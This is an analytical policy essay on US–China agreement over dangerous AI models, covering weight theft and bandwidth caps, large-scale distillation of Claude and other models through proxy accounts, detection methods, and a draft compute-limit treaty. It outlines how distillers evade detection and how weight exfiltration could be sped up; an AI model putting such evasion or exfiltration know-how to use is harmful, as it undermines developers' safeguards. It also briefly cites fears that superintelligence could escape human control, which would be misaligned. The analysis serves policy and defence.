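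AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems several times in 2026, which suggests that a given attack now takes less skilled labour than it did when RAND drew up its classes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone hackers attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer token (a digital key) to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. None of these victims was a laboratory guarding its weights, and defenders can use agents to find their own weaknesses. But the budgets in RAND's scale are probably out of date, and a developer at SL2 may now face attacks that once required a criminal syndicate.

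### What a slow connection buys

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The time needed to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Z.ai's planned but unreleased GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. At two bytes per weight, that is 6 terabytes, or 48 trillion bits. The smaller model in the table is the same size as the one on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4.

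| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 5 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion weights, two bytes each | 6 TB | 13 hours | 111 days |
| 3 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1.5 TB | 3.3 hours | 28 days |
| 750 billion weights, half a byte each | 0.375 TB | 50 minutes | 7 days |

With the cap, a theft that would have taken one night takes almost four months, during which someone may notice it. The slower connection could still support a useful service. A token takes about four bytes as plain text, so 5 megabits per second carries about 156,000 tokens per second, enough to send 50 per second to each of about 3,000 people.

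A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights first, as the table shows. If the developer keeps copies in 20 data centres, each with its own connection, an attacker inside all of them could take a twentieth of the file from each and finish in under six days. An employee with a portable drive avoids the network. The cap also doesn't protect training methods, since a one-megabyte document can be sent out in less than two seconds. The extra months help only if someone examines the traffic.

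Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, but it did not publish the speed.

### Where the developers stand

The limits on outgoing data are part of the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3. The company designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups. It did not design them to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have privileged access or can get it. ASL-3's target is therefore close to RAND's SL3, but it leaves out part of the insider threat that SL3 is supposed to cover.

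Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models the company rates "high" in danger, but does not use RAND's scale. Outsiders can't tell from these policies and self-assessments whether the controls work.

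Independent estimates are rough. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". If the guess is right, these laboratories can keep out most lone criminals but not an intelligence service that makes them a priority. This is probably the best-supported part of the second claim, although it relies on expert judgement rather than a known theft. The US government seems to share the concern. According to Government Executive (2026), the president issued a memorandum in June 2026 telling senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models.

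Less is known about Chinese developers. The blogger multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, notes that most of the known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, so their makers have little to protect. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, but not model weights. This suggests that DeepSeek's security was poor at the time, but it is a single incident and may not be representative of other Chinese developers.

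Chinese developers are starting to hold models back, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen model. Their security will therefore matter more, because a stolen model could spread despite its developer's decision not to release it. An agreement that left such models with their developers would depend on security in both countries and on some way to check it.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

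Distillation requires no break-in. It began as a way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models, and they still use it for that. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to each possible answer. In a language model, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

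−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to w as the next token and q(w) is the probability the student gives it. The sum over all tokens is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Commercial services usually show only the tokens that the model chose. An outside imitator therefore trains on the text alone and needs many more examples to make up for the missing probabilities.

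A competitor can collect reasoning, grades and practice tasks from a closed model, as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's staff asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave them worked solutions for a student model to copy. They also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in further training. Other distillers use the teacher model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

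Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these customers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary users. The model's owner sees all this traffic but may not recognise it as distillation, because each request looks normal by itself. Anthropic's staff noticed thousands of near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. They attributed one campaign to Moonshot by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of its senior employees. Distillers are learning to hide better. A Jamestown Foundation review of dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 found some that develop ways to obscure evidence of copying.

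The answers used to distill a model cost little compared with a frontier training run. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, which it linked to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $7.5 million at $50 per million tokens, the price that Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives for Anthropic's expensive Fable model. Answers five times as long would cost about $38 million, still well below the hundreds of millions of dollars that some frontier models cost to make.

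Ordinary access can expose a few of a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. But that layer is a tiny part of a model, and nobody has shown how to recover a whole frontier model from its answers.

### Accusations and denials

The US government took up the complaint in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He called for closer intelligence sharing with the companies. The day before, a House committee advanced a bill to list those responsible and authorise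 sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

This differs from the theft of weights, though the two are easily confused. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the Chinese entities as breaking into American networks to extract the models. Kratsios himself describes people who obtained access under false pretences and used it in forbidden ways. They broke the terms of service, and perhaps the law, but they did not take the weights.

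On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally accused six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and said which American models each had used. They said that DeepSeek, for example, had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes the cautious wording on Beijing's role. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that the government directed them.

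They also criticized DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

Two days later, Anthropic reported that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. These included the 151 million from May to July that it attributed to Alibaba, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. In February it had reported 16 million exchanges by three firms, including 13 million by MiniMax and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

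The total is an imperfect measure of distillation. According to Exame, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers. Such exchanges can become training data, but they also let a company sell Claude's work as its own. Anthropic's successive counts also can't be added together. In June it had counted 28.8 million exchanges by people linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and that period overlaps with the later one. Part of the rise since February may also come from better detection.

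The Chinese embassy in Washington called the agencies' accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, it said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though its training data from the web probably included text by other companies' models. Both statements concern particular models, so neither rules out that the company distilled American models at other times.

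The accusers hold much of the evidence. Anthropic competes with these firms and favours tighter export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to stress how much they depend on American models. Still, the accusations are specific, and three companies and three agencies have made similar ones. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, but its exact volume and the Chinese government's role remain uncertain.

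American developers can also be accused of double standards. CyberScoop notes that they face lawsuits over their own training data, and Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI trained on OpenAI's output. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) places NSTM-4 among several American efforts to stop China from catching up. That reading makes distillation an awkward subject for a safety agreement, because measures that Washington presents as containing dangerous abilities can look to Beijing like protection for American companies. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group nevertheless thinks that the two governments could discuss distillation once they have built more trust, as he told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust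 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### How much of a model carries over

Early experiments suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT in factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

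Imitation worked much better in later experiments that trained models on written-out reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned an open Qwen model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with R1, a model about 20 times larger. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's examples. This was cooperative distillation, since DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning. Mathematics also suits the method because a program can discard wrong answers. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still take stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

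So distillation can pass on much of a well-defined skill to a student that already has a good general grounding, but it can't supply that grounding cheaply. Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. The 151 billion tokens assumed above for the Alibaba campaign would be about 1% of that. By volume, distillation can only be a supplement, although the three agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six firms build models. It may still account for a large share of the skills that models acquire late in training. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the originals.

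Hacking is the dangerous ability most likely to transfer through distillation, because it grows out of coding and multi-step tool use, which developers sell openly and distillers target. Biology is harder to distil directly, because developers' filters block many of the answers a student model would need. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models while it was developing GLM-5.3, but nobody has shown how well that model would have done without American data. Anthropic also says only one distillation case up to August involved its Mythos or Fable class of models. Unless that case was Z.ai's, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview's results on exploits using answers from weaker models, which suggests that its own work contributed a good deal.

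The safeguards are less likely to carry over. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples include refusals, but a competitor who wants useful answers has little reason to keep them. The teacher's external filters don't transfer at all. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, as Z.ai tried to do with GLM-5.3, so distillation often produces a weakly protected copy but doesn't have to.

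### Blocking distillers, and the new chip rule

In July 2026, Uren doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could stop distillation. In October, however, Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The company had made it harder to probe Claude's hidden reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It puts its false alarm rate below 0.1% (Reuters, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic*, 2026).

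Anthropic described the evidence as early, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the figures would look better if a distiller found a new way to avoid detection. Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. If the 0.1% rate applies to single requests, it would flag 100,000 of every 100 million legitimate ones. The three agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them, so a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers and never know.

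The Reuters report of November 2026 in The Business Times gives some support from the other side, though it relies on unnamed people. One said that GLM-5.5 had missed its planned November release partly because American safeguards had become more effective. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. That partly supports Uren's doubts, since one developer's defences are less useful when a competitor's model is easier to copy. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, so the safeguards had not stopped it from publishing new models.

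By then the US Commerce Department had added another obstacle. From 19 November, data centres outside the United States need a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Operators already providing such services have 90 days to get one. The rule closes a gap in chip export controls, which had not stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

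Moonshot trains mainly on rented chips overseas. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. It has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The person who spoke about GLM-5.5 thought the rule could delay it into 2027. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and companies that want it relaxed have an interest in making its effects sound serious.

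The threshold is low enough to constrain the training of frontier models, but not distillation. If 750 H100s run at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the proposed threshold for the top tier of models, would take them more than ten years. Fine-tuning an existing model on 151 billion tokens, using 50 billion of its weights for each token, takes about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or less than two days on the same chips. The rule can therefore slow the training of new base models, but a company that already has a good one can still distil into it without a licensed data centre.

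## How copies outside an agreement defeat it

The third claim in the case for early agreement is that a control regime fails if enough capable copies lie outside it, and that waiting makes this more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty detailed enough to test this claim. The group wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, because they think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. Hacking and biological weapons are secondary concerns for them, but limiting who may build strong models would require many of the same mechanisms.

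### A draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections and updates the rules.

The treaty would mainly limit computing power. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (fine-tuning and other further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP. Any new training of a model older than the treaty would count as post-training. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed limit, and Chinese standards-writers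 would place the top tier of models at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

Inspectors can't count a developer's FLOP from outside, so the treaty relies on controlling chips. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors would monitor these chips with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, and would track new chips from the factory onwards.

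The treaty also restricts research that would make training much cheaper or chips more efficient. Governments would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. If a state broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres in military strikes. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them permanently.

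Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for this yet. In the version they presented at a 2026 conference, they mention a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Models that already exist

Inspectors under this treaty would check almost entirely physical things, such as AI chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and draw a lot of power. But a model's weights are easy to hide. A state that withdrew could surrender its chips, but nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy of a model. The military strikes would also need a data centre to hit, and copies on private machines would not be in one.

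Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many would have open weights, and they concluded that stopping people from using those was not feasible. They would therefore cap how much anyone may improve an older model.

Leaving copies of older models outside an agreement is acceptable only if those models aren't already dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They insist that the world must stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once such systems exist, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Running is harder to police because training needs fast connections between chips. Inspectors can prevent training by allowing only slow cables, but the chips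 can still answer questions. Someone would have to look at the questions to tell harmful ones from harmless ones, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how reliable such monitoring would be.

The assumption has become weaker since then, at least for hacking, because anyone can now download K3 and GLM-5.3. The treaty's chip limit would not stop people from running them. It measures a cluster by its operations per second and ignores its memory. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each could run K3. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but is about as fast, so the two servers would count as 16 H100s, which is the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

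### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a rule-breaker needs to get from compliance to a forbidden capability, and other states have only that long to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would dismantle AI chips and the industry that makes them, so that a rule-breaker might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips and monitor them, so that people could keep using existing AI services. Their treaty therefore depends on catching a forbidden training run before it ends.

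Someone who already has a copy of the model can skip the training run and needs only enough computing power to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it. The table compares training the model with starting from a copy, for a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It uses the treaty drafters' assumption about speed, which comes to about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each H100. The fine-tuning example uses 300 million tokens on a model that applies 50 billion of its weights to each token.

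| Task | FLOP | On 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model at its original cost | 10²⁶ | 200 years | 3.2 years |
| Train it once the cost has fallen a hundredfold | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days |
| Fine-tune a copy | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 hours | 1.5 minutes |

The table covers only arithmetic. A developer starting from scratch also needs data and engineers, and has to work through some failed attempts. Someone fine-tuning a copy may spend weeks collecting examples, and a very large model may need more memory than 16 chips have. Still, the gap between the first and last rows is so wide that these complications hardly matter.

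The gap also affects the chance of detection. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A rule-breaker with a copy needs only a few servers, whereas one without a copy needs either several years or a site that inspectors would probably find, if the work still takes as much computing as it did originally.

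A group with a copy of a strong model could exceed the treaty's cap on post-training in less than three months, using a cluster too small to need declaring. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly because a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap on training, but it would reach the 10²³ FLOP cap on post-training in 73 days. Although the treaty forbids such use of small clusters, inspectors would not routinely visit them.

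### The falling cost of a fixed capability

People without a copy also get closer each year to being able to train an equally good model, because developers keep finding ways to do it with less computing power. If the computing power required falls by a factor of r each year, a drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP takes log 100 / log r years.

| Yearly improvement | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
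|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Any rate, with leaked weights | 0 | 0 |

A cluster of 16 H100s could complete a 10²² FLOP training run in about a week, and the draft treaty would not require approval for it.

The lowest and best-known rate comes from the eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, which was also used above to estimate the value of stolen methods. Given their uncertainty range, the hundredfold drop would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. They used tests of models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, so they missed the later gains from training models to reason.

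The middle rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share the same methods. They got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, F can therefore fall by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1, which means no improvement at all, to 50.

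The highest rate, 16× per year, is the low end of the 16 to 60 range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures how quickly followers can match a level that someone else has already reached, which is the right quantity for studying spread. But the range depends on test scores. One commenter on the LessWrong copy thought 16 to 26 was reasonable for the falling cost of a given score but too high for real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. MIRI also has an interest in finding fast progress, which strengthens its case for a treaty.

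The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that the fall is several-fold each year but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more when developers use more compute. If that is right, small developers benefit less than the yearly averages suggest. For someone who has to build the model himself, a wait of roughly two and a half to four years seems a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess.

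The treaty's limits also weaken as the compute needed to train a given model falls. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, or cover very small ones from the start. Chips also improve, by about 1.3 times a year for the same money. Scher and colleagues restrict research largely because they fear that ordinary home computers would otherwise become dangerous eventually, and they don't want governments to monitor those. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, which they equate with about two years of ordinary progress. If MIRI's later estimate is right, the limits would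 weaken much faster than they would at the factor of 3 a year that the treaty's drafters assumed.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Cheaper training helps leading developers as well as those behind them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where each budget buys more capability. As an example of the access effect, they note that training a program to recognise pictures at a set level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Meanwhile, developers with large budgets used the same improvements to build far better systems.

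The largest developers are therefore likely to meet a dangerous capability first. By the time smaller groups can reproduce it, the leaders should have stronger models, which they could use for defence, such as finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues argue that society has to prepare between the first discovery and its spread to malicious users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, that period ends immediately for that model. In hacking, open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months, far less than the two and a half to four years estimated above for someone who has to wait for costs to fall.

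A strict cap on training could weaken the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues show that when performance reaches a ceiling, smaller developers catch up, because the leaders stop improving while access keeps getting cheaper. Under a legal ceiling, defenders would keep their existing models but could not train better ones, so any progress outside the treaty would help attackers catch up. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by also restricting research. The treaty therefore depends on these research limits, which are probably its hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative kind of AI unnoticed.

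### More holders, more chances of release

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument about access in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial or mixed ones, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, he argues, someone would sooner or later have used one against a city.

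Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states have a limited ability to stop individuals from preparing an attack or to solve global problems together, and among billions of people a few would want to cause destruction. Bostrom does not claim to know that such capabilities are possible. His possible remedies include much stronger global government and, at the extreme, constant surveillance of everyone, which many people would consider a disaster in itself.

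Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium or plutonium. The scarce ingredient of a strong AI model is the computing power for training, and anyone with a published copy of the model's weights no longer needs it. The comparison is imperfect because a model isn't a weapon, and someone who wants to start a pandemic still needs materials, equipment and skill. Still, it explains why supporters of early agreement care so much about controlling the weights. Governments can police a few companies while a dangerous capability requires a large data centre, but they would have to police far more people once it requires only a file and two servers.

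A release doesn't require bad intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each independently judges whether the action would do good, and each is slightly mistaken. The most optimistic member acts even if all the others decide against it, so the larger the group, the more likely someone is to take a harmful action by mistake.

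Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, and that each developer able to publish one like it has a probability p of doing so over some period. If n developers decide independently, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, the chance is about 10% for two developers, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Even with p at 1%, the chance for fifty developers is almost 40%. The chance of theft rises in much the same way, since each additional holder is another place to steal from.

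Developers read the same test results, worry about the same governments and copy each other's policies, so their decisions aren't independent and the true chance may be lower than the formula gives. It may instead be higher, because once one company has published a model, others can argue that their own release adds little.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group should defer to the group's judgement. A treaty could require this of developers who would not do it voluntarily, and it is easier to agree on one while there are few developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped without binding anyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues also fear that states will build secret data centres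 as they realise how much AI matters for their power, though they think large ones probably don't exist yet.

### How much leakage a regime can survive

A treaty can be useful without recovering every copy. Large-scale harm may still require a lot of computing power, which the treaty could control. Pilz and colleagues note that computing power determines how many copies of a model someone can run at once, so leading developers could use far more copies for defence than a small group could use for attack.

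This argument is most convincing for the danger that worries Scher and colleagues most, a model doing AI research on a scale large enough to produce superintelligence. Such a model would probably need data centres full of chips, and inspectors could look for those. The argument is less convincing for hacking. The language model used in one intrusion may have cost about $17 to run. If it cost the same for each of Vapor Panda's more than 200 targets, running it for the whole campaign cost about $3,400. Computing power matters least in biology, where one person might need only a few weeks of advice and the hard part is the laboratory work.

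Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. More efficient methods accounted for about a factor of 3 a year, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also predicts that the cost of reaching a given capability will keep falling quickly. At a factor of 5 a year, an attack that costs $1 million in computing today would cost $8,000 in three years. Defenders would benefit too, but an attacker who can't afford his plan this year may soon be able to.

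How much leakage an agreement can tolerate therefore depends on the type of harm. In hacking, a leaked model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, and a treaty could still keep stronger models from spreading. Ten criminal groups with a copy are also less of a problem than a thousand. In biology, a single copy might be enough for a catastrophe if a model could guide a novice through the whole process, which nobody has shown. Governments could still screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict laboratory equipment, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, and these measures work however many copies exist.

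Nuclear history gives some support to the view that a leaky agreement is better than none. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though four more countries acquired the bomb. They argue that an agreement on superintelligence can't tolerate similar failures, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Someone worried mainly about hacking doesn't have to accept such a strict standard.

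Whether copies outside a control regime defeat it depends partly on how dangerous the copied model is. The draft treaty would still work if weak models were published, and it was written on that assumption. If a model that is dangerous merely to run were published, the treaty's central method would fail, because monitoring new training does not stop people from running an existing model. The treaty could still prevent people from building something worse.

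### Acting before the danger is clear

Early rules may control the wrong things. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model. They would rather limit capabilities, but developers can't confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Compute is easier to measure, but a limit on it can miss small specialised models. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Similar tools could one day help design biological weapons. The treaty would also forbid a large general model with no dangerous abilities unless the technical body granted an exception.

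Compute limits can also go out of date. Reasoning models get some of their ability from working longer on each question, which doesn't count toward training FLOP. Scher and colleagues list this as an early sign that training compute may become less decisive. Their treaty lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the Executive Council has to approve any change lasting more than 30 days. Either the United States or China could therefore block a sensible correction, including the loosening of a rule that had proved pointless.

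An unnecessary agreement would do considerable harm. The drafters list lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspections would expose secrets, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Someone who thinks current models pose little danger can reasonably prefer to collect evidence first, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024. There may be several years to do so if costs fall by a factor of 3 a year and developers keep their strongest weights private, but almost no time if costs fall by a factor of 16 a year or a developer publishes the weights.

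The strongest reason for acting early anyway is that governments can relax a limit that proves unnecessary but can't recall a published model. However, limits can be hard to remove because institutions often outlive their purpose, and patients can't get back the years in which a restricted model might have helped to find a treatment. The argument is also much stronger for delaying the publication of a particular model than for halting training worldwide. A delay does little harm if the fear turns out to be mistaken, and it preserves the option of not publishing.

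Scher and colleagues sketch a plan to introduce their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations, research on verification and the tracking of chips. The United States and China would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Negotiations over binding limits would begin only in the third stage. This is more realistic politically than introducing the whole treaty at once, but it fits badly with their warning that the world must stop before dangerous models exist, because developers could keep publishing weights throughout the first two stages. Their separate list of measures that governments should start on now partly addresses this problem. It includes work with China on standards for open weights and for tests of whether models could help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

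## Why rival powers might cooperate, and when they would not

The fourth claim in the case for early agreement is that neither the United States nor China can stop the spread of dangerous models alone, and that each has reason to want to stop it. Few people dispute that neither can stop it alone, since developers in both countries make models that others could misuse. It is less certain that each has reason to want to, because a government may fear what criminals will do with published models and still want its own companies to publish them, since its country gets much of the benefit and shares the harm with everyone else.

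### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to let their developers publish a dangerous model. A state that publishes gains a benefit b, for example through sales, influence abroad and faster research at home. Criminals in any country can use a published model, so it does harm h to each state. Each state cares only about its own result.

If every release adds fresh harm, a state that publishes a model gains a benefit b and suffers a harm h, whatever the other state does. Each state therefore publishes whenever b is greater than h. If both publish, each also suffers harm from the other's model and ends up with b − 2h. When b is between h and 2h, this is worse than the zero each would get if both abstained, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. They need a binding deal, because each would gain by breaking a mere promise. If b is greater than 2h, both do better by publishing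 and have nothing to agree on.

If the benefit a state gets from publishing (b) is less than the harm it suffers from doing so (h), it is worse off publishing even when its rival publishes too. Both states then refrain from publishing without any agreement, which is called parallel restraint.

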